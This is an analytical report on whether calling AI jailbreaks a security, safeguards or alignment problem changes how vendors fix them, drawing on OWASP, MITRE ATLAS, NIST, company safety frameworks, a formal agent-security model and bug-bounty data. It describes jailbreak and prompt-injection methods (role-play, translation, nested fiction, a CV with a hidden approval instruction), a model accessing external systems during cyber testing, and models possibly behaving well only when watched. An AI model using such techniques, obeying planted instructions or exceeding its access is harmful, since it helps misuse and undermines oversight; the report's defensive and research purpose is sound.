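# Does calling jailbreaks a security problem or an alignment problem change how they get fixed?

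## What a jailbreak is and what would count as a fix

A jailbreak is a way for a user to prompt an AI model that gets past the model's refusals or the safeguards around it. The word comes from mobile phones. After the first iPhone came out in 2007, owners "jailbroke" their phones to install software that Apple did not allow (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*). A user who jailbreaks a chat model usually gets an answer that the developer meant the model to withhold, such as instructions for making a weapon.

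Security specialists record a jailbreak as a vulnerability, as they would a flaw in a web browser. Safety teams inside AI companies tend to treat it as a gap in their protection against misuse, and alignment researchers read it as evidence that training did not instil the behaviour the developer intended. This report calls these the security, safeguards and alignment labels. It is hard to tell whether the label changes what anyone does about a jailbreak, partly because people in the field use "fixed" to mean at least four different things.

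### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model's developer first trains it to continue text from an enormous collection. At that stage the model has little tendency to refuse anything, and will continue a dangerous recipe much as it would a harmless one. It learns to refuse during a later stage, safety training, in which people rate sample answers and the developer trains the model towards the kind they rated well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such ratings a flawed proxy for good behaviour, and adds that what a model learns this way does not always carry over to situations outside its training. For instance, chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data. So developers also collect or construct jailbreaks and train the model to handle them properly, which researchers call adversarial training. This method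 requires specific examples of failure, and attackers keep finding new ones.

A business that builds a product on the model then adds its own instructions, which users normally don't see. An airline might tell the model to discuss only flights. Developers train their models to rank the instructions they receive, and *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) condenses several vendors' documents into one ranking. The rules that the developer trained into the model come first, followed by the instructions of the platform, the business and the user, in that order. Web pages, uploaded files and other text that the model reads while working have no authority. But all of this reaches the model as one stream of text. The model learns to follow the ranking in training, and nothing inside it enforces the ranking.

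Classifiers are smaller AI systems outside the model that check requests or answers and block some of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about a model released that June, explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests it believes are harmless. It calls this range of requests the "safety margin". A user who only just gets past the classifier therefore usually gets help only with harmless tasks. Staff also look for patterns of misuse afterward.

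A jailbreak can act at any of these points. Against a model with no other safeguards, it only has to defeat the safety training, often by wrapping the request in a role or a story. If classifiers screen the input and output, the prompt and the answer must also look harmless. Saying that somebody jailbroke a product therefore doesn't specify which part failed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model that the company released in two forms, with different levels of safeguards. Somebody who gets Fable 5.1 to do a blocked task may have beaten a classifier without learning anything about the model's safety training.

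### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to write insults about real people. A user asks for a comic play in which one character insults the user's boss, and the model writes the insults as dialogue. This is a jailbreak, though a harmless one. The user wrote the whole prompt and is pleased with the result. If anyone is worse off, it is the boss, who wasn't in the conversation. *Beware EviLLM* (2026), a paper on attacks that make models write insecure code, observes that in many jailbreaks it is unclear who the victim is.

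In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants text that corrupts the result for a user who did nothing unusual. For example, a recruiter asks an AI system to score a pile of CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the system to approve the application, and the model follows the instruction. This example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

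Direct prompt injection, where the user's own text overrides the business's instructions, falls between these. For example, a user might get a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor.

| | Who writes the attacking text | What it defeats | Who usually bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The developer's safety training or safeguards | People outside the conversation, if anyone |
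| Direct prompt injection | The user | The instructions of the business running the product | That business |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | The instructions of the user or the business | The user or the business |

Many attacks are both jailbreaks and prompt injections, but some are only one. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and target, and prompt injection by its method, which is using untrusted text to override trusted instructions. The support bot that praises a competitor has broken only the shop's rules, so the attack on it is not a jailbreak. A jailbreak sent to a model that has no instructions from a business has nothing to override, so it is not a prompt injection.

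Everyday usage is looser still. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, complained in March 2024 that people were confusing it with jailbreaking (Willison 2024, *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*). OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a widely used list of security risks, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection (Pozo Ramos, *jailbreak*). "Instruction-override failure" can serve as a single term for both, but the distinction matters when choosing a fix. Pozo Ramos recommends throttling accounts that keep probing the guardrails, which makes sense when the account holder is the attacker but not when the account holder is the recruiter.

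### Vulnerability, patch, misuse, alignment

In security work, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attacker do something the system's owner means to prevent, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the weakness. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep whatever a visitor types separate from the commands, so the database never executes it. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks one part as instruction and another as data. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way programmers mitigated SQL injection. So even a failure that everyone classes as a security problem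 may have no patch in the ordinary sense.

Misuse means that a person uses a system to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on safeguards, separates preventing misuse from preventing malfunctions, such as factually wrong answers. A jailbreak involves both, since the user intends to misuse the model and the model's refusal malfunctions.

Alignment is how closely a trained model's behavior matches what its developer intends, including in situations that training did not cover. By this definition, a jailbreak is informative even if it harms no one. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) suggests that a successful jailbreak could mean the model learned its safety goals imperfectly, so a competing goal, such as following instructions, easily overrides them. The paper also raises the possibility that the model behaves well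 only when it appears to be observed. A jailbreak alone is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

### Four meanings of "fixed"

The narrowest claim a developer can make is that it has blocked one technique. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a prompting technique that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new classifier and reported that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. A fix like this can block nearly every use of one technique and still miss a new phrasing. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study from the testing organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) adapted published jailbreaks rather than copying them, because providers patch the exact prompts that circulate widely, while the underlying mechanism still works with new wording. David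 C warns against blocking known phrases for much the same reason.

Even the narrow claim may be false. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item, Anthropic marked a researcher's jailbreak report "resolved", but the researcher later found that the same prompts still worked on Claude. This is one person's account, reported secondhand, and "resolved" may have meant only that someone closed the ticket.

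A developer can claim more: that a whole class of techniques has become expensive. Here the evidence is a price. Timm and colleagues looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning single techniques that unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. In July 2026 they estimated that finding one by automated random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Such prices depend on the attacker's toolkit, and this team left out methods that query a live model again and again and adjust to its replies. It found no universal jailbreak for the older GPT-5.5 either. Yet the UK's AI Security Institute had found one within six hours of testing in April, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank. (The tests were some months apart, and OpenAI may have changed its safeguards in between.)

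Calling jailbreaks an alignment problem suggests a different kind of fix, one that changes the model's own disposition so that it would decline a harmful request however the user framed it, even with every filter switched off. Refusing blunt requests more reliably does not prove that a model has changed in this way. *SoK* (Wu and Amini, 2026) finds that newer models have much stronger built-in safety than the generations on which researchers developed many of the known attacks, but that this does not imply robustness to jailbreaks. Convincing evidence would be refusal under framings that the developer never trained on, though there is always another framing to try. Anthropic thinks that making any model fully robust is "probably impossible". The June repair could not have been this kind of fix, because a new classifier does not change the underlying model.

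Last, a fix may limit the damage a successful attack can do. David C favours this approach for indirect injection. He wants ordinary, non-AI controls on what the system can do, and cites the rule that when a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to sensitive tools, so an instruction hidden in the email could do little. This approach works less well for jailbreaks, because the harm usually lies in the answer itself, and permission settings can't undo it once the user has the answer. Defenders can still look for patterns of misuse afterwards, or take measures of the sort CNAS lists, such as verifying identity before granting access and hardening the computer systems that a jailbroken model could help to attack.

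In its post on Fable 5, Anthropic says that the reported technique is blocked, that successful jailbreaks take a lot of effort to produce, and that further layers limit the damage if one gets through. Each statement needs its own evidence, because a company can be right about one and wrong about the others.

### Separating the label from everything else

If a survey found that vendors fix prompt injections in weeks but leave jailbreaks open for months, that wouldn't show that the security label speeds up repairs. Injections mostly carry that label and jailbreaks mostly don't, but the two also differ in other ways, any of which could produce the gap even if the label had no effect. An injection tends to hurt a customer, who complains, whereas the user behind a jailbreak got what they wanted. An injection may also give the vendor something definite to repair. EchoLeak, one of the working exploits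 that Damianakis and Psounis cite, let an attacker extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking on anything, and it has an entry in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A vendor can close the route by which data leaves a product even if the model remains as easy to confuse as before. There is no such route to close when a model will discuss a forbidden subject under a hundred different framings.

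A jailbreak's severity can change while the model's failure stays the same. In a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic imagines a model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell, a real software flaw. In December 2021, the jailbreak would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak scores zero.

One way to isolate the effect of the label is to look at a single failure that different bodies labelled differently, such as the June finding on Fable 5. The US administration treated it as a jailbreak from a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic called it a potential narrow jailbreak. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) says that Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review the report, wrote that the behaviour was not a guardrail bypass and that any attempt to fix it would only weaken the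 model for defenders. The responses ranged from export controls to a plea to leave the behaviour alone, but the labels may not explain that range, because the parties also disagreed about severity and only one of them could issue export controls. Anthropic built its new classifier while maintaining that the technique exposed nothing beyond routine defensive work, which suggests that government pressure mattered at least as much as the company's own classification.

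A vulnerability note from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, offers a cleaner comparison. It describes a jailbreak called Inception, which nests one fictional scenario inside another, and lists eight affected products, each from a different vendor. The technique and CERT/CC's label are the same for all eight, so one can ask how each vendor classified the report internally and what it did next.

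The other way is to follow one organization as it changes its label. If a company moved jailbreak reports from its safety team's inbox to its security bug bounty, and the models and kinds of report stayed the same, a change in response times or in the type of repair would be decent evidence that the label matters. A new model or a public scandal in the same month would spoil the comparison.

The effect might also come earlier, when someone decides whether a report counts as a jailbreak. A well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator published what he presented as a bypass of Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true one has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activity. Anthropic's draft severity scale uses the word more broadly. On that scale, a jailbreak may unblock only minor behaviours,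 and the lowest band is for findings that give an attacker nothing new. A bypass that fails the definition given to SecurityWeek could therefore still be logged as a lowest-priority jailbreak on the scale.

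## How security catalogues, company safety frameworks and alignment researchers classify a jailbreak

When a model gives a user something its developer has ruled out, security specialists, company safety teams and alignment researchers would largely agree on what happened, but they classify it differently. Security catalogues focus on how the user got past the refusal, company safety frameworks on how dangerous the answer was, and alignment researchers on what the lapse implies about the model's training.

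### Security catalogues

OWASP publishes a list of risks for people who build applications on language models, such as the team behind a shop's support bot. The top entry in the 2025 edition, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, defines jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the attacker's input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. According to the entry, application developers can reduce prompt injection through the instructions they give the model and the way they handle inputs, but preventing jailbreaks takes continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. The shop's team can't make those updates because it rents the model from a vendor. It can add a filter or switch to another model, but otherwise it has to wait for the vendor. OWASP therefore classifies jailbreaking as a security risk but leaves most of the repair to the people who train the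 model.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its top 10 security risks for LLM applications in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the ten headings, and none of them is jailbreaking. Prompt injection still comes first, ahead of leaks of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which covers AI systems with more power to act than their job requires. Practitioners ranked it first despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. A community vote carried 75 percent of the weight and incident data only 25, according to a vendor's blog post, HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, so the ranking mostly measures what practitioners worry about. They probably worry more about injected instructions in agents than about jailbroken chatbots, since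 excessive agency climbed from sixth place to third in the same edition.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps a catalogue called ATLAS that sorts attacks on AI systems by what the attacker wants to achieve at each step. *LLM Jailbreak* (technique AML.T0054) can serve two of these purposes. The first is defence evasion, in which the attacker gets past the model's guardrails to obtain confidential information or a convincing phishing email. The second is privilege escalation, in which the attacker gains new powers, for instance by making an AI agent run its tools on their behalf. Defenders counter evasion by improving the guardrails, but they can also counter escalation by limiting what the agent may do.

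MITRE also defines jailbreaks more broadly in ATLAS than most people do. It includes altering a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that the model stops refusing. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can do this, and the developer cannot patch a copy on someone else's computer.

D3FEND, a sister catalogue of defences, normally links each attack technique to the digital objects it touches, such as files or processes, and links those objects to countermeasures. MITRE has listed no such objects for jailbreaks and invites contributions. Perhaps nobody has done the work yet, but it is also not obvious which objects MITRE could list, because a jailbreak prompt is ordinary text sent through the channel the vendor built for ordinary text.

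In its March 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks first by the attacker's objective. For models that classify or predict, the objectives are to make the system unavailable, corrupt its results or extract private data, which closely follow the traditional aims of computer security. For generative models NIST adds a fourth objective, enabling misuse, which includes jailbreaks. It classes them as direct prompting attacks that get round restrictions on a model's output, and lists indirect prompt injection separately. The fourth objective was necessary because the first three all describe damage to the system, its owner or the people whose data it holds, and a jailbreak may harm none of these.

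Academic schemes classify attacks differently. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) sort attacks by whether data or a model is acting, and whether it acts on data or a model. They put jailbreaks in the data-to-model group, with training-data poisoning and harmful fine-tuning. This grouping is consistent, but it doesn't much help whoever has to make the repair, because poisoning changes the model and a jailbreak does not.

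### A jailbreak in formal terms

The catalogues define jailbreaks in words. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, try to do it exactly, for agents that act through tools. They begin from the observation that no action is secure or insecure in itself. An agent that deletes a file may be tidying up on its owner's orders or obeying a line that an attacker planted in a web page, and the command is identical in both cases. So they first write down everything that bears on whether an action at step $t$ is authorised:

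$$C_t = (p,\ Tr_{t-1},\ M_t,\ E_t,\ S_{auth,t},\ G)$$

Here $p$ is the user's prompt, $Tr_{t-1}$ is the record of earlier actions and their results, $M_t$ is the agent's memory and $E_t$ is the state of the systems around it. $S_{auth,t}$ is the set of authenticated sources, such as a user who has logged in, and $G$ records which sources may access which others.

Next they introduce "oracle functions", which return correct answers that real systems can only approximate. The function $H_p$ returns the user's objective, $o_0$, given the prompt. $H_{Tr}$ equals 1 if the agent's record so far serves that objective and 0 if it doesn't, and $H_a$ does the same for a single action. Two more functions identify which inputs the agent treated as instructions and where each came from.

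An action is secure only if four conditions hold at once:

- Task alignment: $o_0$ lies in $O$, the set of objectives the agent is allowed to pursue, and $H_{Tr} = 1$.
- Action alignment: $H_a = 1$.
- Source authorisation: every instruction behind the action came from an authenticated source, or the action serves the user's objective anyway, as when a user tells the agent to follow a recipe on a website.
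- Data isolation: information flows only where $G$ permits.

In a jailbreak, the source is authorised but the objective is wrong ($o_0 \notin O$). The paper's example is an authenticated researcher who asks a biological research agent how to weaponise anthrax. The researcher is entitled to give the agent instructions, and no private data leaks.

Both kinds of prompt injection fail in other ways. In direct injection, the objective is inside $O$ but conflicts with the business's instructions, as when a customer gets a support agent to reveal its pricing algorithm. The same request might be proper from an internal auditor. Indirect injection requires both an unauthenticated source and an action that does not serve the user's objective.

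This explains why much of the ordinary security toolkit is of little use against jailbreaks. Logins, permissions and records of where text came from help establish who is giving the instructions. In a jailbreak that is the user, who is allowed to give them, so everything depends on $O$.

Siu and colleagues describe $O$, the set of allowed objectives, in two ways that don't quite agree. They first say that the model's safety training defines it, and later that it is an ideal set that safety training only approximates. Under the first description, a harmful request that the model never learned to refuse is an allowed objective, so making it can't be a jailbreak. Under the second, someone outside the model has to write the ideal set, presumably the developer in its usage rules, and a successful jailbreak shows where training failed to reproduce it. Either way, the security definition of a jailbreak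 depends on a set that security people do not write. The second description seems more useful, and it is very close to the alignment label.

They also hold that an agent should refuse objectives outside $O$ in any context. This is hard to reconcile with how companies work. Anthropic, for example, exempts some trusted users from its classifiers, so for such dual-use work, whether an objective is allowed depends partly on who is asking.

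The notation also has three fixable problems. The paper defines $H_p$ as a function whose values lie in $O$, which taken literally makes jailbreaks impossible. The third condition is redundant in the combined formula, because any action that meets the second condition also meets the third, although Siu and colleagues intend it to cover cases such as a recipe site that chooses which of the user's payment cards to charge. Finally, when $o_0$ falls outside $O$, the formula classifies every possible action as insecure, including a polite refusal. This last problem matters most here, because a vendor counting successful jailbreaks needs to classify what the model did, and the formula classifies only the request.

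The framework does help with MITRE's second purpose, privilege escalation. Suppose an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent fetches the figures using access the employee lacks. Siu and colleagues call this a "confused deputy" attack, an old term in computer security, and distinguish it from jailbreaking. The conventional fix is to run each request with the permissions of the person who made it. Some of what ATLAS classifies as jailbreaks can therefore be properly patched, but the anthrax request can't be, because the answer itself is harmful.

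### Company safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for the most severe risks from their models. All three frameworks separate misuse by people from misbehaviour by the model itself, and they put jailbreaks under misuse. Their "security" provisions are mainly about stopping thieves and rogue insiders from getting at the model's weights. A jailbreak that a security specialist would log as a vulnerability is therefore usually a safeguards issue in the companies' terms.

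Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, centres on a table of four capability thresholds. The first covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon. For these models, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it built for this purpose, along with red-teaming (hiring or inviting people to attack the system), bug bounties and threat intelligence to track jailbreaks. It recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong case that attackers will find the protections "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking".

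The adverbs make the standard much easier to meet. A jailbreak that works once, or for a week, does not defeat such a case. The recommendation is stricter for models that could help create novel weapons, where the case should hold against well-funded teams as well as individuals.

The third threshold is for misaligned models in high-stakes settings and does not involve jailbreaks. Anthropic wants evidence that a model either cannot carry out sabotage unnoticed or lacks the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage, together with monitoring and limits on what the model can access inside the company. The fourth threshold, for models that can automate research, does involve jailbreaks, but again among the precautions against malicious users. One of Anthropic's goals at that level is an internal red team that finds potential jailbreaks better than all its bug bounty participants combined.

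The misuse view treats jailbreaks and theft as two ways to get access to an unguarded model, as an older entry in the policy's changelog shows. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard to prevent theft by some insiders. Part of its reasoning was that the weapons scenario involves many people with access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a stolen copy to give them that access. By that reasoning, a universal jailbreak can matter more than theft, even though the company handles the two under different headings.

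The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required generally available systems to pass intensive red-teaming before release. The current version relies more on argument. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering its models' capabilities, its mitigations and the remaining risk. It must also publish a risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report's case is adequate. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendations on known weapons, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

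OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has separate appendix sections for safeguards against malicious users, safeguards against a misaligned model, and security controls. It puts robustness to jailbreaks in the section on malicious users, where the suggested evidence includes red-teaming, the results of jailbreak bounties and benchmarks, and how often jailbreaks appear in monitoring. OpenAI uses this evidence to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of this second version, promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the standard "super vague" and found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough for either misuse or misalignment.

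In May, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August the company was preparing another version. It was doing so because an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, without any outside user jailbreaking it. OpenAI responded by tightening network access and permissions in its research systems, and by pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. These are mostly containment measures, which would do little to stop a customer from jailbreaking a model with a prompt.

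Google DeepMind has the most explicit approval step before release of the three. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further precautions. When a model reaches one, according to Google DeepMind (2025), staff develop safeguards and write a safety case, an assessable argument that the risk has fallen to an acceptable level. The model goes on general release only if a governance body reviews and approves the case. The company treats deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately works against human control, under a separate heading.

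In April 2026 Google DeepMind merged its misalignment category with the one for automated machine-learning research, according to an outside summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. It also raised the security level required for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. After both changes, the framework still classifies jailbreaks as something a threat actor might do.

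In all of these frameworks, a jailbreak matters in proportion to the harm it could enable. The comic play that insults somebody's boss falls far below every threshold. Other company policies may forbid it, but no company would delay a release over it.

In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which fell short of what it thought more capable models required. Johnson (2026) reports this in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoting an essay by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Amodei also described holding back one model from full use inside the company while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls.

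The two decisions correspond to the two sides of the policy. The public release waited for better classifiers because outside users might misuse the model. Inside the company, the worry was presumably more about what the model itself might do, and the remedy was closer supervision. Amodei (2026) makes the same distinction elsewhere in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that the risk of misuse depends on a system's safeguards and how developers test them, while the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train the system and how well they can see what it is doing.

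The policy does not seem to have required the release pause. It commits Anthropic to delays in two scenarios, both of which involve models capable enough to automate AI research and depend partly on what competitors are doing. Neither scenario covers classifiers that fall short of the standard for a stronger model. But the policy allows voluntary pauses, and Anthropic had amended the wording in April to make this clearer.

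The pause is decent evidence against the idea that companies act urgently only on problems they call security vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave up revenue over a weakness it classified as a safeguards problem, and no entry in a vulnerability catalogue prompted it. The label probably didn't create the urgency, though, since more capable models make any given hole in the filters more dangerous, whatever anyone calls it. The label may have affected the choice of remedy. The stated condition for resuming releases was better classifiers, which need not reduce the model's own tendency to help with a weapon.

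### The argument that jailbreaks reveal misalignment

Many alignment researchers study that willingness itself. Their central term is goal misgeneralisation, which means that a model trained on correct examples learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but departs from it in new situations. The standard example is an AI agent that learns a video game in which the coin is always at the far right of the level. When researchers move the coin, the agent runs past it to the far right. The agent still plays competently, but it learned the wrong goal, and nothing in training could have revealed this.

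Applied to jailbreaks, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers want the model to follow a simple rule: don't help people do things that will foreseeably cause serious harm.
2. This is about as easy as alignment gets. The rule is all over the text that models learn from, and developers have spent years reinforcing it.
3. The model knows the rule. It refuses a plain request for a nerve agent recipe and can explain what is wrong with supplying one.
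4. The same model supplies the recipe when the user changes only the form of the request, by translating it, say, or setting it in a story.
5. So the model did not learn the intended rule. It learned something narrower that happened to give the same answers on the training examples.

People who make this argument are usually also disputing the view, held by some researchers, that capable models will absorb human values more or less by default because human writing is full of them. That view looks weaker if models fail at the easiest case after so much effort. But if a developer got rid of jailbreaks after years of patching, that would show only that alignment is achievable with a lot of trial and error, not that it is easy.

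The fourth premise was easier to defend a few years ago, when simple changes of wording worked on nearly every model. Timm and colleagues, using a limited set of tools, found no universal jailbreak for some of the leading models. The best models may have learned the rule, but a tester who attacks a finished product can't easily tell whether the model refused or a classifier blocked the attack. To find out, someone has to attack the model with the classifiers switched off, and usually only the developer can arrange that.

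Most objections are to the third premise or to the step from it to the conclusion. One is that a jailbroken model may have the right values but poor judgement. Many jailbreaks use a false story in which helping would be the decent thing to do. A person who unlocks a door for a burglar in a stolen police uniform has made a mistake, but we wouldn't say they approve of burglary. Such a jailbreak could only work on a model that responds to moral reasons, so its success is weak evidence that training instilled some moral values.

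This seems right for the jailbreaks it describes, but it doesn't cover many others. Translating a request into another language doesn't give the model a false belief about what the recipe is for, and neither do the near-gibberish strings that automated searches find. In those cases the model has everything it needs to recognise the harm and complies anyway. Still, saying that the model "knows" the request is harmful may be an overstatement, because a model that can explain the danger when asked directly might not use that knowledge while it writes the answer, much as a person can know a grammatical rule and still break it in conversation.

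A second reply is that jailbreaks are evidence of imperfect training and nothing more. On this view, it's better to ask in which situations a model goes wrong, how badly, and for how long than to ask whether it is aligned. A 2023 theoretical result by Yotam Wolf and colleagues gives this view some support. They showed that, within their mathematical framework, if a model has any probability of showing a behaviour, some prompts will bring it out, and longer prompts can do so with greater probability. Training that makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it therefore leaves prompts that an attacker can use to bring it out.

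If that holds for real models, almost any training would leave a jailbreak, so the existence of one is little evidence of how good the training was. Better training makes jailbreaks harder to find. An encrypted file also opens for the right input, but people still consider encryption secure because guessing the key would take longer than anyone has. The comparison is too favourable to language models, because cryptographers can estimate how long the guessing would take, and no one can yet do that for a search through all possible prompts.

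The third reply is that alignment is a property of a character the model plays, not of the model as a whole. A language model can produce the speech of many characters, and safety training makes one of them, the helpful and harmless assistant, the default. Some jailbreaks work by getting the model to speak as a different character. On this view, the assistant's values may still be intact in those cases, because the assistant isn't the one talking.

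This is a plausible description of some jailbreaks, and it suggests a specific fix, which is to make the default character harder to dislodge. It is less convincing as a defence of the model. A developer who trains a harmless assistant wants users to get that assistant even when they push for something else, so a model that drops the character under pressure still falls short of what the developer wanted. Some jailbreaks also involve no change of character, and the reply doesn't cover those.

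I would not be the first to notice that these explanations can all be true of different jailbreaks.

A false story, a translated request and a role-play may each exploit a different weakness, and judging all jailbreaks as one category obscures these differences. Together, they are strong evidence that refusal is shallower than developers intended, but much weaker evidence that a model has a competing goal of its own.

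This also helps explain why the company frameworks leave jailbreaks out of their misalignment provisions. Those provisions cover models that deceive or sabotage the people in charge of them, whereas a jailbroken model is doing what its user asked. Still, both concerns assume that behaviour trained from examples can fail in unfamiliar conditions. If a model's refusals can fail this way, its honesty could too, and the developer might then have no attacker to expose the failure.

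### One request under three labels

A hypothetical chatbot has no tools and is protected by safety training and a classifier. A user logs in normally and asks for a thriller scene in which a chemist explains how to make a nerve agent. The model writes the scene with real instructions, the classifier misses them, and the user reads the answer.

A security analyst can easily classify this case. OWASP would call it jailbreaking, a form of prompt injection. In ATLAS it is AML.T0054, used for defence evasion because there are no tools through which to gain privileges. In NIST's taxonomy it is a direct prompting attack that enables misuse, and in the formal framework the objective lies outside $O$ while the source is authorised. The analyst can record all of this without knowing any chemistry, but the record won't show whether the instructions work, which determines how worrying the case is, or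 why the model wrote them rather than refusing.

The safety team first checks the chemistry. Under Anthropic's first threshold, it matters whether the answer would significantly help someone with a science degree build a weapon, and whether the technique is reliable enough to get the remaining steps. If the instructions are wrong, or no more useful than a library book, the finding is less serious. If they are good, the obvious repair is to retrain the classifier on stories like this one. The team can do that without learning why the model treated a fictional chemist differently from a real one, and the framework does not require it to find out.

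An alignment researcher would study that difference in treatment. The researcher might vary the story, or drop it and keep only the dialogue format, to see which change makes the model refuse again. The finding would be just as interesting if the chemistry were useless, provided the model had attempted a correct answer. This classification doesn't cover how serious the leak is, how many other users could repeat it, or who should deal with it, which is nearly everything a company needs to act the same day.

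If a classifier catches the nerve agent scene before the user sees it, the safety team sees a safeguard that worked, and the security analyst sees an attack that got past one defence and failed at the next. The alignment researcher sees the same failure as before, because the model still wrote the scene. If nothing catches the output but the user asked for an insulting play about their boss instead, the attack keeps the same ATLAS number and the catastrophic-risk frameworks no longer apply. The alignment researcher still sees a model that dropped a rule because somebody called the request fiction.

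## Who receives the report and who pays for it

Someone who jailbreaks a model and wants to tell its developer must choose where to send the report. Most large developers run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and publish a list of those that qualify. Reports of flaws on the list go to security staff, often with a promised response time. Other reports may go to a general safety address or through a feedback button, usually without payment. Companies write these lists in terms such as "jailbreak" and "prompt injection", so if labels affect what happens to a report, they should affect who receives it and whether the reporter is paid.

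### What AI vendors accept

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI companies handle reports of flaws. They took the companies from the research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories, including large models, coding assistants and data analysis platforms. They excluded companies that merely put a chatbot on their website. They searched company websites, the main bounty platforms and the wider web for each company's reporting rules. They found no reporting channel for 96 companies. Of the other 168, only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their rules.

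Piao and colleagues split the relevant text of those 48 policies into 422 passages and sorted the passages by theme. To check that different people would sort them the same way, two of the authors independently coded the same 100 passages and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the share of passages on which the two coders agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The coders' kappa was 0.816, which is high, and one author then coded the remaining passages alone.

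This is how often the policies placed some of the main kinds of flaw in or out of scope:

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

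Of the vendors that mentioned prompt injection, 71% accepted it, compared with 27% for jailbreaks. The numbers are small. If vendors treated the two alike, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 5% of the time (by Fisher's exact test), and if a single vendor had decided the other way, the result would have been unremarkable. Some vendors probably also appear in both rows, which the test doesn't allow for. The contrast between jailbreaks and data access is much harder to attribute to chance.

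The other 253 companies took no explicit position on jailbreaks, which doesn't necessarily mean they refuse to handle them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has a disclosure policy that doesn't mention AI flaws. It still patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent, evidently without needing a category for the attack first.

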